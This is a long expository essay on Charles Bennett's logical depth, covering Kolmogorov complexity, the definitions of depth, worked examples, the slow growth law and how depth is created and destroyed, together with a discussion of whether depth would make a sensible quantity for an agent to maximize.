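# Logical depth as a thing to maximize, and the deep but pointless strings that long computations produce

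## Order, randomness and the search for a measure of organization

Logical depth measures how much computation it takes to produce an object from a concise description. Charles Bennett, a physicist and computer scientist at IBM Research, proposed it in the 1980s to quantify what physicists loosely call organization or complexity, the property that living things, books and fossils have and that crystals and gases lack. Some authors, including Bennett, have also treated depth as a measure of value. If depth is valuable, it matters which objects are deepest, and these need not be the living things, books and fossils that first suggested the measure.

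A salt crystal seems trivial because one small arrangement of atoms repeats in every direction, and a flask of gas seems trivial for the opposite reason, that its molecules could be almost anywhere. A bacterium does not seem trivial. Entropy, which measures disorder, is the obvious physical quantity to try as a measure of this difference, but it ranks the bacterium between the other two. Entropy grows with the number of microscopic arrangements that would look the same from outside. For equal amounts of matter, it is low in the crystal, high in the gas and somewhere between in living tissue.

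Free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work, is also a poor measure of organization. Bennett points out in *Complexity in the Universe* (1994) that a human body has less of it than a vat of nitroglycerine. He also considers a bottle of sterile nutrient solution. If one live bacterium is added, it multiplies into a dense culture, which has less free energy than the solution had but is more organized. Nearly all of the increase in organization comes with the first cell, because one bacterium seems much more complex than none, while a bottle full of its descendants seems only slightly more complex than one. Organization differs in this way from mass and energy, which double when a second identical bottle is added.

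Organization is hard to measure partly because people tend to treat order and randomness as opposite ends of a single scale. *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (Dehghani, 2025), a review of complexity measures, treats them as independent properties that often occur together. The path of a chaotic system, for example, is hard to predict from moment to moment but stays on a well-defined geometric shape. On this view, a pure sine wave is regular and white noise is random, but both are trivial, and complexity is a third property that needs its own measure. Intermediate entropy is not enough to identify complexity, because a crystal with half its atoms scrambled has it too.

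### Objects as strings of bits

Comparing a crystal with a genome requires a common format. Algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics in which Bennett worked out his measure, uses finite strings of bits. Some objects are easy to encode this way. DNA has four letters, so each letter takes two bits. The genome of the gut bacterium *E. coli* is about 4.6 million letters long, so it becomes a string of about 9 million bits. A simple model of a magnet, in which each atom points up or down, needs one bit per atom.

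A gas is harder, since positions and velocities vary continuously. The usual remedy is coarse-graining, which means dividing the possible positions and velocities into small cells and recording which cell each molecule occupies. Zurek (1989), in *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy*, measures the disorder of a gas only up to an assumed resolution. Finer cells give a longer string, so the number of bits depends partly on the observer. In the discussion printed with Bennett's 1994 paper, Zurek argued that this matters less than it seems, because observers who can communicate easily will also agree on which coarse-grainings are simple.

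Bennett worked with descriptions of states because he wanted complexity to be a property of an object's structure rather than its behavior, since a dead body, a book or a fossil does nothing and still seems complex. But the string for an object doesn't show whether anyone has a use for it, so a measure that works on the string alone ignores usefulness.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The next ingredient is a computer. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple imaginary machine and argued that it could carry out any calculation a person could do by following a fixed procedure. A universal computer is a machine of this kind that can imitate any other if its input begins with a description of that machine. A laptop would be one if it had unlimited memory. A universal computer's programs are themselves strings of bits.

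The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print x and halt. Ray Solomonoff arrived at the idea in 1964 while working on induction, and Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin reached it independently, Kolmogorov in 1965 while working on information and Chaitin in 1966 while working on randomness (Bédard, 2025, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*). Unlike the entropy of a message source, K applies to a single object and needs no assumption about the probabilities with which different strings arise.

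The three strings below are each a million bits long. The program lengths are rough estimates for an ordinary programming language.

| String | A short program for it | Rough length of the program |
|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | Print "0" a million times | 100 to 200 bits |
| The first million binary digits of π | Compute π and stop after a million digits | A few thousand bits at most |
| A million coin tosses | Print the following, then the tosses themselves | Slightly more than a million bits |

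In the first program, the number "one million" takes 20 bits, and the rest is the loop. The program for π also needs some arithmetic, but it stays short however many digits it prints. The last is a literal program, which contains its output verbatim and only copies it out. Every string has such a program, so K(x) is never much greater than the length of x.

The digits of π and the coin tosses look alike, both to the eye and in any count of how often 0 and 1 occur. Dehghani distinguishes apparent randomness, where a string has high statistical entropy, from true randomness, where it has high Kolmogorov complexity. π has only the first. Human writing falls between the extremes. *Romeo and Juliet* shrinks a good deal under simple compression because its words recur, as Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* notes, but a search through the first trillion Turing machines would almost certainly not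 find one that prints the exact text.

The choice of computer changes K by only a bounded amount. A program for one machine runs on another if one puts a translator in front of it, and the translator's length doesn't depend on the program. For simple machines the translator takes perhaps a few thousand bits, which is small compared with a string of a million bits. The physicist Andy Albrecht raised with Bennett the awkward case of an operating system that prints the human genome whenever someone presses H. Bennett replied that nobody could fairly call such a machine simple, and that even if one perversely adopted it as the standard, values of K would shift by at most a constant, the information content of the human genome.

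### Why most strings are incompressible

A string is incompressible if no program much shorter than the string can produce it. Almost all strings are incompressible, which can be shown by counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ − 1 programs shorter than n − c bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2ᶜ has a program more than c bits shorter than itself. With c = 20, this is fewer than one string in a million. A run of a million fair coin tosses will therefore almost certainly have no program shorter than 999,980 bits.

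Nobody can, in general, prove that a particular long string is incompressible. Giving a short program that prints a string proves that it is compressible, but proving that it is incompressible would require knowing what every shorter program eventually prints. No general method can tell which of those programs will ever halt. Bennett remarks that a string that looks like a record of coin tosses might be the output of a small program that runs for a very long time.

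K is a poor measure of organization because it ranks coin tosses and hot gases highest. In *Measuring Complexity*, the computer scientist Nick Szabo (1994) observes that a hot gas and the DNA of a California condor both take a great many bits to describe, so the number of bits alone does not distinguish them. Bennett argues that K reflects the wrong part of a genome. Natural selection determines some of the sequence and leaves the rest to chance. Proteins that do the same job in two species often differ by several percent, because evolution settled on a different version in each. These "frozen accidents" make up most of the shortest description. The parts constrained by function add less, because there are fewer alternatives to specify.

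### From the shortest program to its running time

Bennett kept the shortest program and looked at how long it runs. In a 2012 post, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, he compares the programs that print x to rival scientific theories that explain x. A program s bits longer than necessary contains s bits of assumptions that a better explanation would have derived, and Occam's razor counts against it to that extent. The shortest program is therefore the most plausible explanation of x, and the number of steps it takes is the length of x's most plausible history.

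A literal program, which contains its output in full, is an extreme case of a bad explanation when a shorter program exists. Wiesner and Ladyman (2020), in *Measuring complexity*, compare it to the remark "It just happened" and give a protein as an example. One program lists the positions of the nuclei and the densities of the electrons, so it is very long but runs very fast. Another computes the structure from the laws of quantum chemistry, so it is much shorter but runs for a long time. By Bennett's reasoning, the second program is the better guide to how much had to happen before the protein could exist.

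Running time, unlike program length, separates both extremes from the strings in between. A short program prints the million zeros almost at once. The coin tosses have no short program, so their best explanation is a program that lists them literally, which also finishes quickly. Both strings therefore score low. A high score requires a string whose concise description takes a great deal of computation to expand. The digits of π are a candidate, although nobody has proved that they qualify. In an earlier chapter, *Dissipation, Information, Computational Complexity and the Definition of Organization*, Bennett describes logical depth informally as the number of steps in the causal or deductive path from a thing's plausible origin to the thing itself. The exact definition also considers programs slightly longer than the shortest, so that a small change in the string or the computer does not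 greatly change the result.

### From a measure to a maximand

Szabo wrote that depth "comes closer to measuring value" than a count of bits does. Acting on this view means making depth a maximand, the quantity that an agent or an ethical theory tries to make as large as possible. This requires much more of the measure than the usual test, which ranks a few familiar objects, such as a crystal, a gas, a bacterium and a book, and checks the ranking against intuition. A maximizer searches among everything it could make, including things nobody has had a reason to make before, and the test gives little evidence of how well the measure ranks those.

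Two other measures of organization show how this can go wrong. The first is mutual information between distant parts of a body, which is the number of bits saved by describing the two parts together instead of separately. It does well on familiar cases. Cells from opposite ends of an animal carry the same genome with the same frozen accidents, so they share, on Bennett's estimate, at least about a hundred million bits, while remote parts of a crystal share only a few. But smashing a piece of glass with a hammer also creates a large amount of mutual information, because the fracture surfaces match each other atom for atom. Copying random, biologically meaningless DNA with enzymes and stirring the result into a soup creates a large amount too. An agent could therefore maximize this quantity without animals. Bennett rejected it as a measure of organization because trivial processes can produce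 so much of it so fast.

Statistical complexity, the second measure, is the amount of memory needed to predict a process as well as possible. The physicist James Crutchfield, who developed it with Karl Young, described it as zero for ideal randomness, low for simple periodic processes and high for the mixtures in between. But Wiesner and Ladyman show that, for a given number of internal states, a perfectly periodic sequence scores highest, and a longer period raises the score further. Maximizing the measure therefore favors an enormously long pattern that repeats without error.

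Logical depth works better for the broken glass, which could plausibly result from a short process and so has little depth, whereas a fossil is plausible only after a long evolution. That removes one known counterexample, but there may be others. Wiesner and Ladyman hold that any single number captures only some features of a complex system, and that depth captures order and history. An agent that maximized depth would have no reason to preserve any other feature unless doing so increased depth.

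Cryptography suggests a possible counterexample. A hash function quickly maps an input of any length to a short, random-looking string of fixed length, called a digest. Anyone can feed each digest back in as the next input, and for a good hash function nobody knows how to reach the trillionth digest without computing the ones before it. The output would then have a short description and a long computation behind it, as a fossil does, but no meaning. It is unclear whether an agent that maximized depth would fill the world with organisms and cultures or with stored output that nobody wants.

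## How logical depth is defined and why crystals and gases score low

Whether the trillionth digest of a hash chain counts as deep depends on the exact definition of depth, which took Bennett years to settle. The idea first appeared in print in 1977, when Chaitin quoted an unpublished manuscript in which Bennett called a structure deep if it is "superficially random but subtly redundant". Kolmogorov had come close to the idea in 1965, when he noted at the end of the paper in which he defined K that some objects have very short programs that take unrealistically long to run. He planned to study how the length of the shortest program depends on the time allowed, but, as Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin recount in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (2023), he never published on it again. In his own 1988 paper, Bennett tries three definitions of depth, finds a reason to change each one, and settles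 on a fourth.

### The four definitions

Under the first definition, a string's depth is the running time of its shortest program. This measure is unstable because a slow program may be the shortest by only a few bits. For example, the shortest program for some million-bit string might have 999,990 bits and run for 10¹⁵ steps, while a literal program has 1,000,000 bits and finishes in 10⁶ steps. The string's depth is then 10¹⁵. If one bit in the middle of the string is flipped, the slow program can still produce the new string, but it needs about 20 extra bits to specify which bit to flip. This makes it longer than the literal program, so the depth drops to 10⁶. Switching to a slightly different computer can have the same effect.

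Bennett's second definition therefore adds a significance parameter, s. The depth of a string at significance s is the least running time among programs that print it and are at most s bits longer than the shortest one. With s = 50, the literal program is short enough to count both before and after the flip, so both strings have a depth of 10⁶.

This version still depends only on the length of the shortest fast program, not on how many fast programs there are. Bennett thought that 2ᵏ different programs of n + k bits should together carry the same weight as one program of n bits, because a universal computer fed with coin tosses runs a particular program of L bits with probability 2⁻ᴸ. For these probabilities to add up to no more than 1, no program may be the beginning of a longer one, so each program must encode where it ends. Such programs are called self-delimiting. From here on K is measured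 with self-delimiting programs, which adds at most a few dozen bits to its value for a million-bit string.

The algorithmic probability of x, written P(x), is the total weight of all programs that print x. Pₜ(x) is the total weight of those that do so within t steps. Under Bennett's third definition, the depth of x at significance s is the smallest t for which Pₜ(x) is at least 2⁻ˢ times P(x).

Without a time limit, counting all the programs makes almost no difference. By the coding theorem, which Bédard proves in his lecture notes, P(x) is at most a constant factor above 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾, the weight of the shortest program alone. With a time limit, counting them all can make a large difference. Suppose that 2⁴⁰ programs, about a trillion, each have n + 40 bits and print x quickly. Together they weigh as much as one n-bit program, so by the theorem x has a program of about n bits. But the program constructed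 in the proof finds x by running all programs side by side, which is extremely slow. If x has no other program that short, it is deep at s = 10 under the second definition but shallow under the third, because coin tosses would produce a fast program for x about as often as a slow one.

The final definition is about the compressibility of the fast programs. A program is itself a string, so it has a Kolmogorov complexity of its own. A string x is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes x in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits. Equivalently, the depth of x at significance s is

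Dₛ(x) = min { T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| − K(p) < s },

where U is the universal computer, T(p) is the number of steps for which program p runs and |p| is its length.

Bennett gave a technical reason for this last change. It seemed to yield a stronger form of the slow growth law, his theorem that fast processes have only a low probability of turning shallow objects into deep ones. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, point out that the intuition changes as well. The second definition counts a string as deep if all its fast programs are much longer than its shortest program, while the final definition requires all its fast programs to contain redundancy. This is stricter, because a program can be long without being redundant, as with the trillion fast programs above. Picking out one of them takes 40 bits that x does not supply, so a typical one is close to incompressible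 although it is 40 bits longer than the shortest program for x.

The third and final definitions are nearly equivalent. In *On the rate of decrease in logical depth*, Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2017) give a short proof that switching from one to the other doesn't increase the running time and changes s by at most a constant plus the number of bits needed to specify s.

### A string with three programs

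Suppose the three programs below all output a million-bit string x, and no other program for x offers a better combination of length and speed.

| Program | Length in bits | Running time in steps | Compressible by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1,000 | 10¹² | 0 bits |
| Slightly longer | 1,040 | 10⁹ | About 40 bits |
| Literal | About 1,000,000 | 10⁶ | About 999,000 bits |

The shortest program is incompressible, because a shorter program that printed it could also be used to produce x. The second program is compressible, because one can compute x from its 1,000-bit program and then search for a 1,040-bit program that prints x within 10⁹ steps. This example ignores the length of the search instructions. The literal program consists almost entirely of x, so 1,000 bits are enough to reproduce it too.

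The depth of x at significance s is the running time of the fastest program that is compressible by fewer than s bits.

| Significance s | Programs that qualify | Depth of x |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Shortest only | 10¹² |
| 50 | Shortest and slightly longer | 10⁹ |
| 1,000,000 | All three | 10⁶ |

The depth is 10¹² for every s up to 40, then 10⁹ until s reaches about 999,000, and 10⁶ after that.

Significance here has something close to its statistical meaning. If coin tosses supply the programs, x comes from the 1,040-bit program about once for every trillion times it comes from the 1,000-bit one, so anyone who claims that x took only a billion steps to make is proposing a one-in-a-trillion coincidence. Setting s = 10 rules out coincidences rarer than about one in a thousand, including this one, but s = 50 allows it. Setting s = 1,000,000 allows any explanation, even that a million coin tosses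 happened to produce x. Significance is useful only up to roughly the difference between a string's length and its Kolmogorov complexity, because beyond that point the literal program always qualifies.

Vereshchagin and Shen also describe a related measure, computational depth, which is measured in bits for a fixed time limit t. It is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, minus K(x). For the string above, it is 999,000 bits at t = 10⁶, 40 bits at t = 10⁹ and zero at t = 10¹². Both measures describe the same trade-off between program length and running time.

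### Why zeros, coin tosses and mixtures are shallow

A computer needs at least one step to write each bit, so no million-bit string can have a depth much below 10⁶. A string is shallow if its depth is close to the minimum for its length. Depth has to be compared with length because a trillion zeros take about 10¹² steps to write, as many as the shortest program for x needs, and nobody would call them organized. An agent that maximized running time alone could increase it indefinitely by printing zeros.

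Finding one fast program that outputs a string and cannot be compressed by s bits is enough to show that the string is shallow at significance s. We will use s = 1,000.

The program "print 0 a million times" is at most 200 bits long and runs in little more time than it takes to write the zeros. Because the program is fast and too short to be compressed by 1,000 bits, the zeros are shallow. Similarly, the program for a perfect crystal lists the atoms in one small cell and repeats the cell in three directions.

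The fast program for **a million coin tosses** is the literal one, which contains the tosses, about 41 bits to mark where they end, and a copying instruction, for which 100 bits should be ample. That makes 1,000,141 bits. By the counting argument given earlier, the tosses almost certainly have a complexity of at least 999,980 bits. Adding an instruction to run the result, which might take another 100 bits, turns any program that prints the literal program into one that produces the tosses. So no program shorter than 999,880 bits can print the literal program. It is therefore compressible by at most 261 bits, which is less than 1,000, so the tosses are shallow too.

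**Half a million tosses followed by half a million zeros** form a string with a complexity of about 500,000 bits, midway between the other two. Vereshchagin and Shen use a string of this kind to show that it is easy to construct something between pure order and pure randomness. The fast program copies out the tosses and then runs a loop for the zeros, finishing in about 10⁶ steps. Shortening this program by 1,000 bits would mean compressing the tosses by nearly as much, which is almost certainly impossible, so the mixture is as shallow as its parts.

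Order and randomness can also be mixed more finely, as in a gas that is denser at the bottom of its container or a crystal with some atoms out of place. Semenov and colleagues discuss a coin that lands on 1 twice as often as on 0. A two-part description of a record of n tosses gives the number of ones and the record's position in an ordered list of all records with that many ones. For a million tosses, this description takes about 918,000 bits and is almost always close to the shortest possible. Decoding it by working through the list would be slow, but arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, achieves nearly the same length and decodes the string in a single pass, so the biased tosses are also shallow.

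Vereshchagin and Shen prove a more general result about combining a string x with a random string y. If y is incompressible even to someone who has x, then x and y together have nearly the same trade-off between program length and running time as x alone, as long as time is measured on a very coarse scale. Adding noise to a string of zeros can therefore raise its complexity as far as one likes without making it deep.

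### How depth changes with the significance level

In the example with three programs, raising s from 40 to 41 cuts the depth by a factor of 1,000. Other strings can have much larger drops. Antunes and colleagues prove that the largest drop in depth that one extra bit of significance can cause in any n-bit string grows faster with n than any function a program can compute, including 2ⁿ and towers of exponentials.

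Their proof uses the fact that no program can compute K. If a short program could, another short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits, which contradicts that string's complexity. For each n, φ(n) is the longest running time among the shortest programs for the n-bit strings. If φ were computable, K would be too, since one could find the complexity of any n-bit string by running every program of up to slightly more than n bits for φ(n) steps and taking the length of the shortest one that prints the string. The same argument works for any function larger than φ, so φ grows faster than every computable function.

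A literal program for the chosen string, by contrast, finishes within a computable time. As s rises from near zero to about n, the depth falls from φ(n) to the running time of the literal program. This fall takes about n one-bit steps, so at least one step must account for about 1/n of it or more. Even φ(n)/n grows faster than any computable function.

The busy beaver function sets an upper limit on depth. BB(n) is the longest running time of any program of at most n bits that eventually halts. It too grows faster than any computable function, because anyone who could compute a bound on it could decide whether a program ever halts by running it for that many steps. The shortest program for x has K(x) bits and does halt, so it runs for at most BB(K(x)) steps, and depth cannot exceed this limit except perhaps at the very smallest values of s. Antunes and colleagues show that the largest one-bit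 drop also grows more slowly than the busy beaver function.

These results concern the worst strings of each length, and they do not show that the depth of fossils or books jumps as much when s changes. But even moderate jumps make it hard to rank objects by depth. The string x has depth 10¹² up to s = 40 and 10⁹ after that. Another million-bit string has depth 10¹⁰ for every s up to 5,000. At s = 10, x is a hundred times deeper than the other string, but at s = 50 it is ten times shallower.

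Bennett's measure sets no exchange rate between running time, which indicates how much must have happened, and significance, which indicates how good the evidence for it is. He considers this a strength. That is reasonable for describing an object, since the whole curve of depth against significance contains more information than any point on it. But maximizing depth requires a single quantity, so anyone who wants to do it must first choose a significance level s or a rule for combining depths at different levels. Bennett's definition provides no basis for this choice.

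### How depth depends on the choice of computer

Changing the computer can shift program lengths by a few thousand bits. That hardly matters for the K of a million-bit string, but significance is a difference between lengths and can be much smaller. On another machine, the 40-bit gap between the two short programs for x could disappear or reverse, but the 999,000-bit gap between the shortest program and the literal one is too large for that. So the claim that x is 10¹²-deep with 40 bits of significance depends partly on the machine, whereas a depth of about 10⁹ at a significance of 100,000 bits should hold on any simple machine, after allowing for differences in speed.

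Those differences in speed can be large. Vereshchagin and Shen note that most natural designs can imitate another machine in time at most polynomial in the original running time, and that for Turing machines with a fixed number of tapes the slowdown is only a constant factor. A quadratic slowdown would turn 10⁹ steps into 10¹⁸. For machines in general, Antunes and colleagues can guarantee only that some computable function relates the two running times. Semenov and colleagues observe that no model of computation is the right one for measuring time. Depths can therefore be compared reliably only when they differ by more than the slowdown between reasonable machines.

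One way to remove this dependence is to measure time in busy beaver units, replacing a running time of t steps with the smallest i for which BB(i) is at least t. This scale is so coarse that differences between machines barely affect the result. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (Bédard, 2020) reports that depth measured this way is the same quantity, up to small corrections, as sophistication, a measure due to Moshe Koppel. A string's sophistication is the length of the smallest structural part among its shortest two-part descriptions, in which one part gives the structure and the other gives the accidental details.

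But the busy beaver scale is too coarse for the objects that interested Bennett. A program that counts to 10¹² needs at most a couple of hundred bits, so 10⁹ steps and 10¹² steps both measure under about 200, as does any other number of steps with a short description. Bennett gave the digits of π as an example of a deep sequence, though their actual depth is a separate question. A computer can produce them in polynomial time, so their depth in busy beaver units is trivial. Bennett therefore kept ordinary running times, which depend on the machine.

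### What one can prove about depth

Proving that x is d-deep at significance s means checking every program that prints x in fewer than d steps. A machine for self-delimiting programs reads at most one bit of its program per step, so these programs all have fewer than d bits, and there are fewer than 2ᵈ of them. One can run each candidate for d steps and keep those that print x, then search for a way to print each remaining program from another at least s bits shorter. If x is deep, the search eventually succeeds and amounts to a proof. Bennett describes the effort as exponential. For d = 10⁹, there could be 2 to the power of 10⁹ candidates, a number with about 300 million digits, so the search is possible only in principle.

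Shallowness is harder to prove. It requires a fast program p for x and a proof that p cannot be compressed by s bits, meaning that K(p) is greater than |p| − s. Chaitin showed that for any consistent system of axioms, there is a number k, roughly the length of the shortest program that lists the system's theorems, such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above k. The system therefore cannot provide the proof about p once |p| − s reaches k.

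Bédard's lecture notes give the argument, which resembles the one for the uncomputability of K. A program can search through all the proofs in the system until it finds one that some string y has a complexity above k, and then print y. If k is large enough, this program is no longer than k bits. If it found such a proof, it would print y, so y would have a complexity of at most k, which contradicts the proof. Bédard suggests that k might be about 5,000 for the standard axioms of set theory, on which mathematicians base nearly all their work. Proving that a record of a million coin tosses is shallow at s = 1,000 would require showing that its literal program has a complexity above 999,000.

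Bennett states in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* that nobody can prove a shallow object shallow. The minor exception is that a program with fewer than s bits cannot be compressible by s bits, so the argument for the million zeros is a complete proof. The argument for the coin tosses is incomplete because it assumes that the tosses have a complexity of at least 999,980 bits, which nobody can verify for a particular string. If someone found a short but very slow program for them, the literal program would be highly compressible, and a string that everyone had taken for noise might be deep.

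## What creates depth, what preserves it and what destroys it

One can rarely prove that a particular string is deep or shallow, but one can often prove how much a known process can change depth. Bennett's main result of this kind is the slow growth law, which *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* states in two forms. A fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability.

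### The slow growth law for deterministic processes

Take a string x and a program q that turns x into another string y in t steps. The law limits the depth of y to roughly the depth of x plus t:

Dᵣ(y) ≤ Dₛ(x) + t + b, where r = s + |q| + c.

Joining two programs takes b extra steps and c extra bits, where b and c are constants. The significance level for the depth of y therefore has to be higher than the level for the depth of x by about the length of q.

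The proof starts with p, the fastest program that prints x and is compressible by fewer than s bits. By definition, p runs for Dₛ(x) steps. Joining p and q with an instruction to run q on p's output gives a program that prints y in little more than Dₛ(x) + t steps. If this joined program is compressible by fewer than r bits, the depth of y at significance r is at most that running time.

An example shows why it is. Suppose s is 1,000, r is 1,700, q takes 500 bits and the joining instruction takes 100. The joined program is then 600 bits longer than p, so if it were compressible by 1,700 bits, it would have a description 1,100 bits shorter than p. Because p is self-delimiting, a computer can tell where p ends inside the joined program, and another 100 bits of instructions should be enough to extract p. That would give a description of p 1,000 bits shorter than p itself. But p is compressible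 by fewer than 1,000 bits, so the joined program cannot be compressible by 1,700.

The length of the program q matters because a long program can contain a deep string. A printing press turns blank paper into a book in seconds because the text is already in the type. The law is informative when q is short compared with the significance level at which y is deep.

This argument depends on Bennett's final definition of depth, because his second one excludes programs much longer than the shortest one, even if they are not redundant. A transformation can discard information, so the shortest program for y may be much shorter than p. The second definition would then exclude the joined program.

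The string with a trillion fast programs, described earlier, would violate the slow growth law under the second definition. A typical one of those programs is nearly incompressible and therefore shallow, but running it would quickly produce a string that is deep by that definition. Bennett said in 1994 that such strings might exist but that this was unproven.

### Random processes

We can model a random process as a program that takes some of its bits from coin tosses. The joined program then consists of p, a few hundred bits of instructions and the tosses. By the counting argument for incompressible strings, the chance that the tosses are compressible by more than k bits is less than 2⁻ᵏ, even if p is available to help compress them. The joined program is therefore almost always compressible by no more than about s + k bits plus the overhead. So the chance that the output is deeper than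 Dₛ(x) + t at that significance is at most about 2⁻ᵏ, which is about one in a million for k = 20 and one in 10³⁰ for k = 100.

The law does not make such a jump impossible. In *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, Bennett (2018) discusses the Boltzmann brain, a working brain that forms by chance in matter at thermal equilibrium. It would seem to have had a long history, but its memories would be of a past that never happened.

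### What an agent can make in a limited time

If a universal computer can simulate an agent and everything the agent uses in T steps from a concise description, then by the slow growth law the agent is very unlikely to have made anything much deeper than T. Bennett uses the same argument to limit the depth that any physical system can produce.

A processor that performs a billion steps a second performs about 3 × 10¹⁶ in a year. An agent with one such processor and only shallow materials cannot reliably make a string of depth 10²⁰ in that time. A cleverer algorithm would not help, because if a short program could produce the string in 10¹⁶ steps, the string would not have a depth of 10²⁰.

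An agent that starts with an object of depth D can reach a depth of about D + T. The value of T also depends on the reference computer. A serial machine needs at least a thousand times as many steps to simulate a thousand processors as to simulate one, whereas a parallel machine might simulate them all at once. Changing the reference computer can alter depths by a polynomial factor, so "much deeper than T" has to allow for that factor too.

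The law gives only an upper limit. A computer can count to 10¹² and then print a single zero, an output that is shallow. Proving that an output is deep requires showing that no equally simple cause could have produced it faster, which Bennett considers much harder than finding an upper limit.

### The flask and the bacterium

Bennett's flask of sterile nutrient solution shows that depth is not a thermodynamic potential, a quantity such as free energy that determines which changes can happen spontaneously. A bacterial culture has less free energy than the solution it grows in. The second law of thermodynamics therefore allows the solution to turn into bacteria without a seed, but in practice it stays sterile.

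Bennett compares the growth of bacteria from a single bacterium in a nutrient solution with the growth of crystals from a seed crystal in a supersaturated solution. Free energy falls in both cases. Even without a seed, both changes are vastly more probable than their reverses, in which bacteria would turn back into nutrients or a crystal would dissolve back into a supersaturated solution. The second law therefore does not explain why bacteria fail to appear in an unseeded nutrient solution. Bennett argues that they fail to appear because a bacterium is deep, the nutrient solution is not, and a few days of chemistry are too short to make up the difference. A single seed bacterium supplies the missing depth, and its descendants add little more, so depth is not proportional to size.

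Depth can grow over long periods even when nothing deep is present at the start. Bennett imagines a sealed, illuminated aquarium that contains only the chemicals from which life might form. In an aquarium of ordinary size, life would almost never appear, and if it did, an accident such as the fish eating all the plants could easily end it. In an aquarium the size of the Earth, life is more likely to start somewhere and less likely to die out everywhere, so the aquarium might contain life most of the time.

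Nobody has proved that the law extends from programs to flasks. The extension assumes that a computer can simulate the chemistry without too much slowdown, which is plausible, and that a bacterium is deep, which is unproved. Bennett calls the law "putative" when he applies it to the flask.

### Copying, padding and noise

The million-bit string x from the earlier example has a shortest program of 1,000 bits and a depth of 10⁹ at any significance between 41 and about 999,000 bits. A hundred copies of x together have nearly the same depth, apart from a shift of a few hundred bits in significance. A short program can write out the copies in about 10⁸ steps, so by the slow growth law their depth is at most about 1.1 × 10⁹. They can't be much shallower than x either, because another short program can quickly cut out a single copy, and the same law rules out turning a shallow string into a deep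 one that way. An agent that wanted credit for every copy would have to maximize a total over separate objects instead of the depth of the whole.

The same reasoning applies to padding x with zeros or coin tosses, since a short program can remove the padding. The padding must be short enough that writing it takes much less time than computing x.

Noise mainly reduces significance. If a random selection of the bits of x is flipped, a list of the flipped positions is enough to turn the noisy string back into x. The significance at which the noisy string is still deep therefore falls by roughly the length of this list. Standard formulas for the length of the list give these approximate values for x:

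| Share of bits flipped | Length of the list, in bits | Significance up to which depth stays near 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11,000 | 988,000 |
| 10% | 469,000 | 530,000 |
| 40% | 971,000 | 28,000 |
| 50% | 1,000,000 | None |

Flipping half the bits at random erases x completely and leaves the equivalent of a fresh run of coin tosses. x is unusually robust to such flips because it is so compressible. A million-bit string with a Kolmogorov complexity of 990,000 bits has only about 10,000 bits of significance, and flipping 0.1% of its bits would remove all of it.

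Cutting an object into pieces often preserves depth as well. Bennett points out that a microscopic fossil can be evidence of an arbitrarily long evolution, and that a fragment of a large system can be as deep as the whole. But whether depth is preserved depends on which fragment survives. Let r be a million coin tosses, and let y be the string that has a 1 wherever r differs from the deep string x and a 0 elsewhere. Since y by itself is statistically indistinguishable from coin tosses, r and y are each almost certainly shallow, but the pair is deep because comparing them bit by bit gives x at once.

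Putting r and y side by side does not break the slow growth law, because the pair was already deep when they were apart. Cryptographers use the same construction, the one-time pad, to encrypt messages. Someone who encrypts a deep text this way and then destroys both the original and the key is left with a shallow string.

### How a reversible system gains and loses depth

Bennett shows depth rising and then falling in a simple model, a cellular automaton. It is a row of black and white cells that all update at each step according to a fixed rule. A cell's next color depends on the present colors of the two nearest cells on each side and on the cell's own color one step earlier. If exactly two of the four neighbors are black, the cell takes the opposite of its earlier color. Otherwise it takes the earlier color again. Two successive rows are enough to run the rule backward as easily as forward,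 so no information is lost.

The row starts as a repeating pattern with one small irregularity. A complicated wake spreads from the irregularity, and Bennett argues that the row's depth at first increases with the number of steps. The shortest description of the row is the rule, the starting pattern and the number of steps, and reconstructing the row from it means running those steps again.

Two successive rows of 5,000 cells take 10,000 bits and fix the entire past and future. If the rule and the starting pattern take 500 bits, the rows reached after about a million steps can be described in only 520 bits, because specifying the number of steps takes another 20. A program that contains the 10,000 bits literally is then compressible by almost 9,500 bits, which makes it a very poor explanation of the row.

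Each time the running time doubles, specifying the number of steps takes about one more bit. After a typical number of steps near 2⁵⁰⁰⁰, describing the history takes 5,500 bits, so the literal program, which lists the cells, is compressible by only about 4,500 bits. Near 2⁹⁵⁰⁰ steps, describing the history takes as many bits as listing the cells. The literal program then counts even at low significance, so the row is shallow and no longer contains evidence of the steps that produced it.

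A finite reversible system eventually returns to its starting state, and the time this takes, the Poincaré recurrence time, can be exponential in the size of the system. Bennett's claim that depth disappears applies to a typical moment after a comparable time. The row after exactly 2⁹⁶⁰⁰ steps could still be extremely deep if the recurrence time is long enough, because the number 2⁹⁶⁰⁰ has a very short description.

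Nobody has proved that the automaton reaches such depths. A faster method might predict its state without repeating its history. Computer scientists don't know whether every long computation that uses little memory has a much faster substitute, a problem known as P versus PSPACE. Because this problem is unsolved, Bennett notes, no one can point to a system that provably generates depth more than polynomial in the memory it uses.

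Most physical systems lose evidence of their past far sooner than this, by approaching thermal equilibrium. When someone asked Bennett about the flask after all the bacteria had died, he said it would probably be pretty deep at first and shallow again once they had decayed to carbon dioxide, water and similar molecules. At equilibrium, a system made of locally interacting parts generally keeps no trace of its initial condition, and random sampling from a simple distribution approximates its state well.

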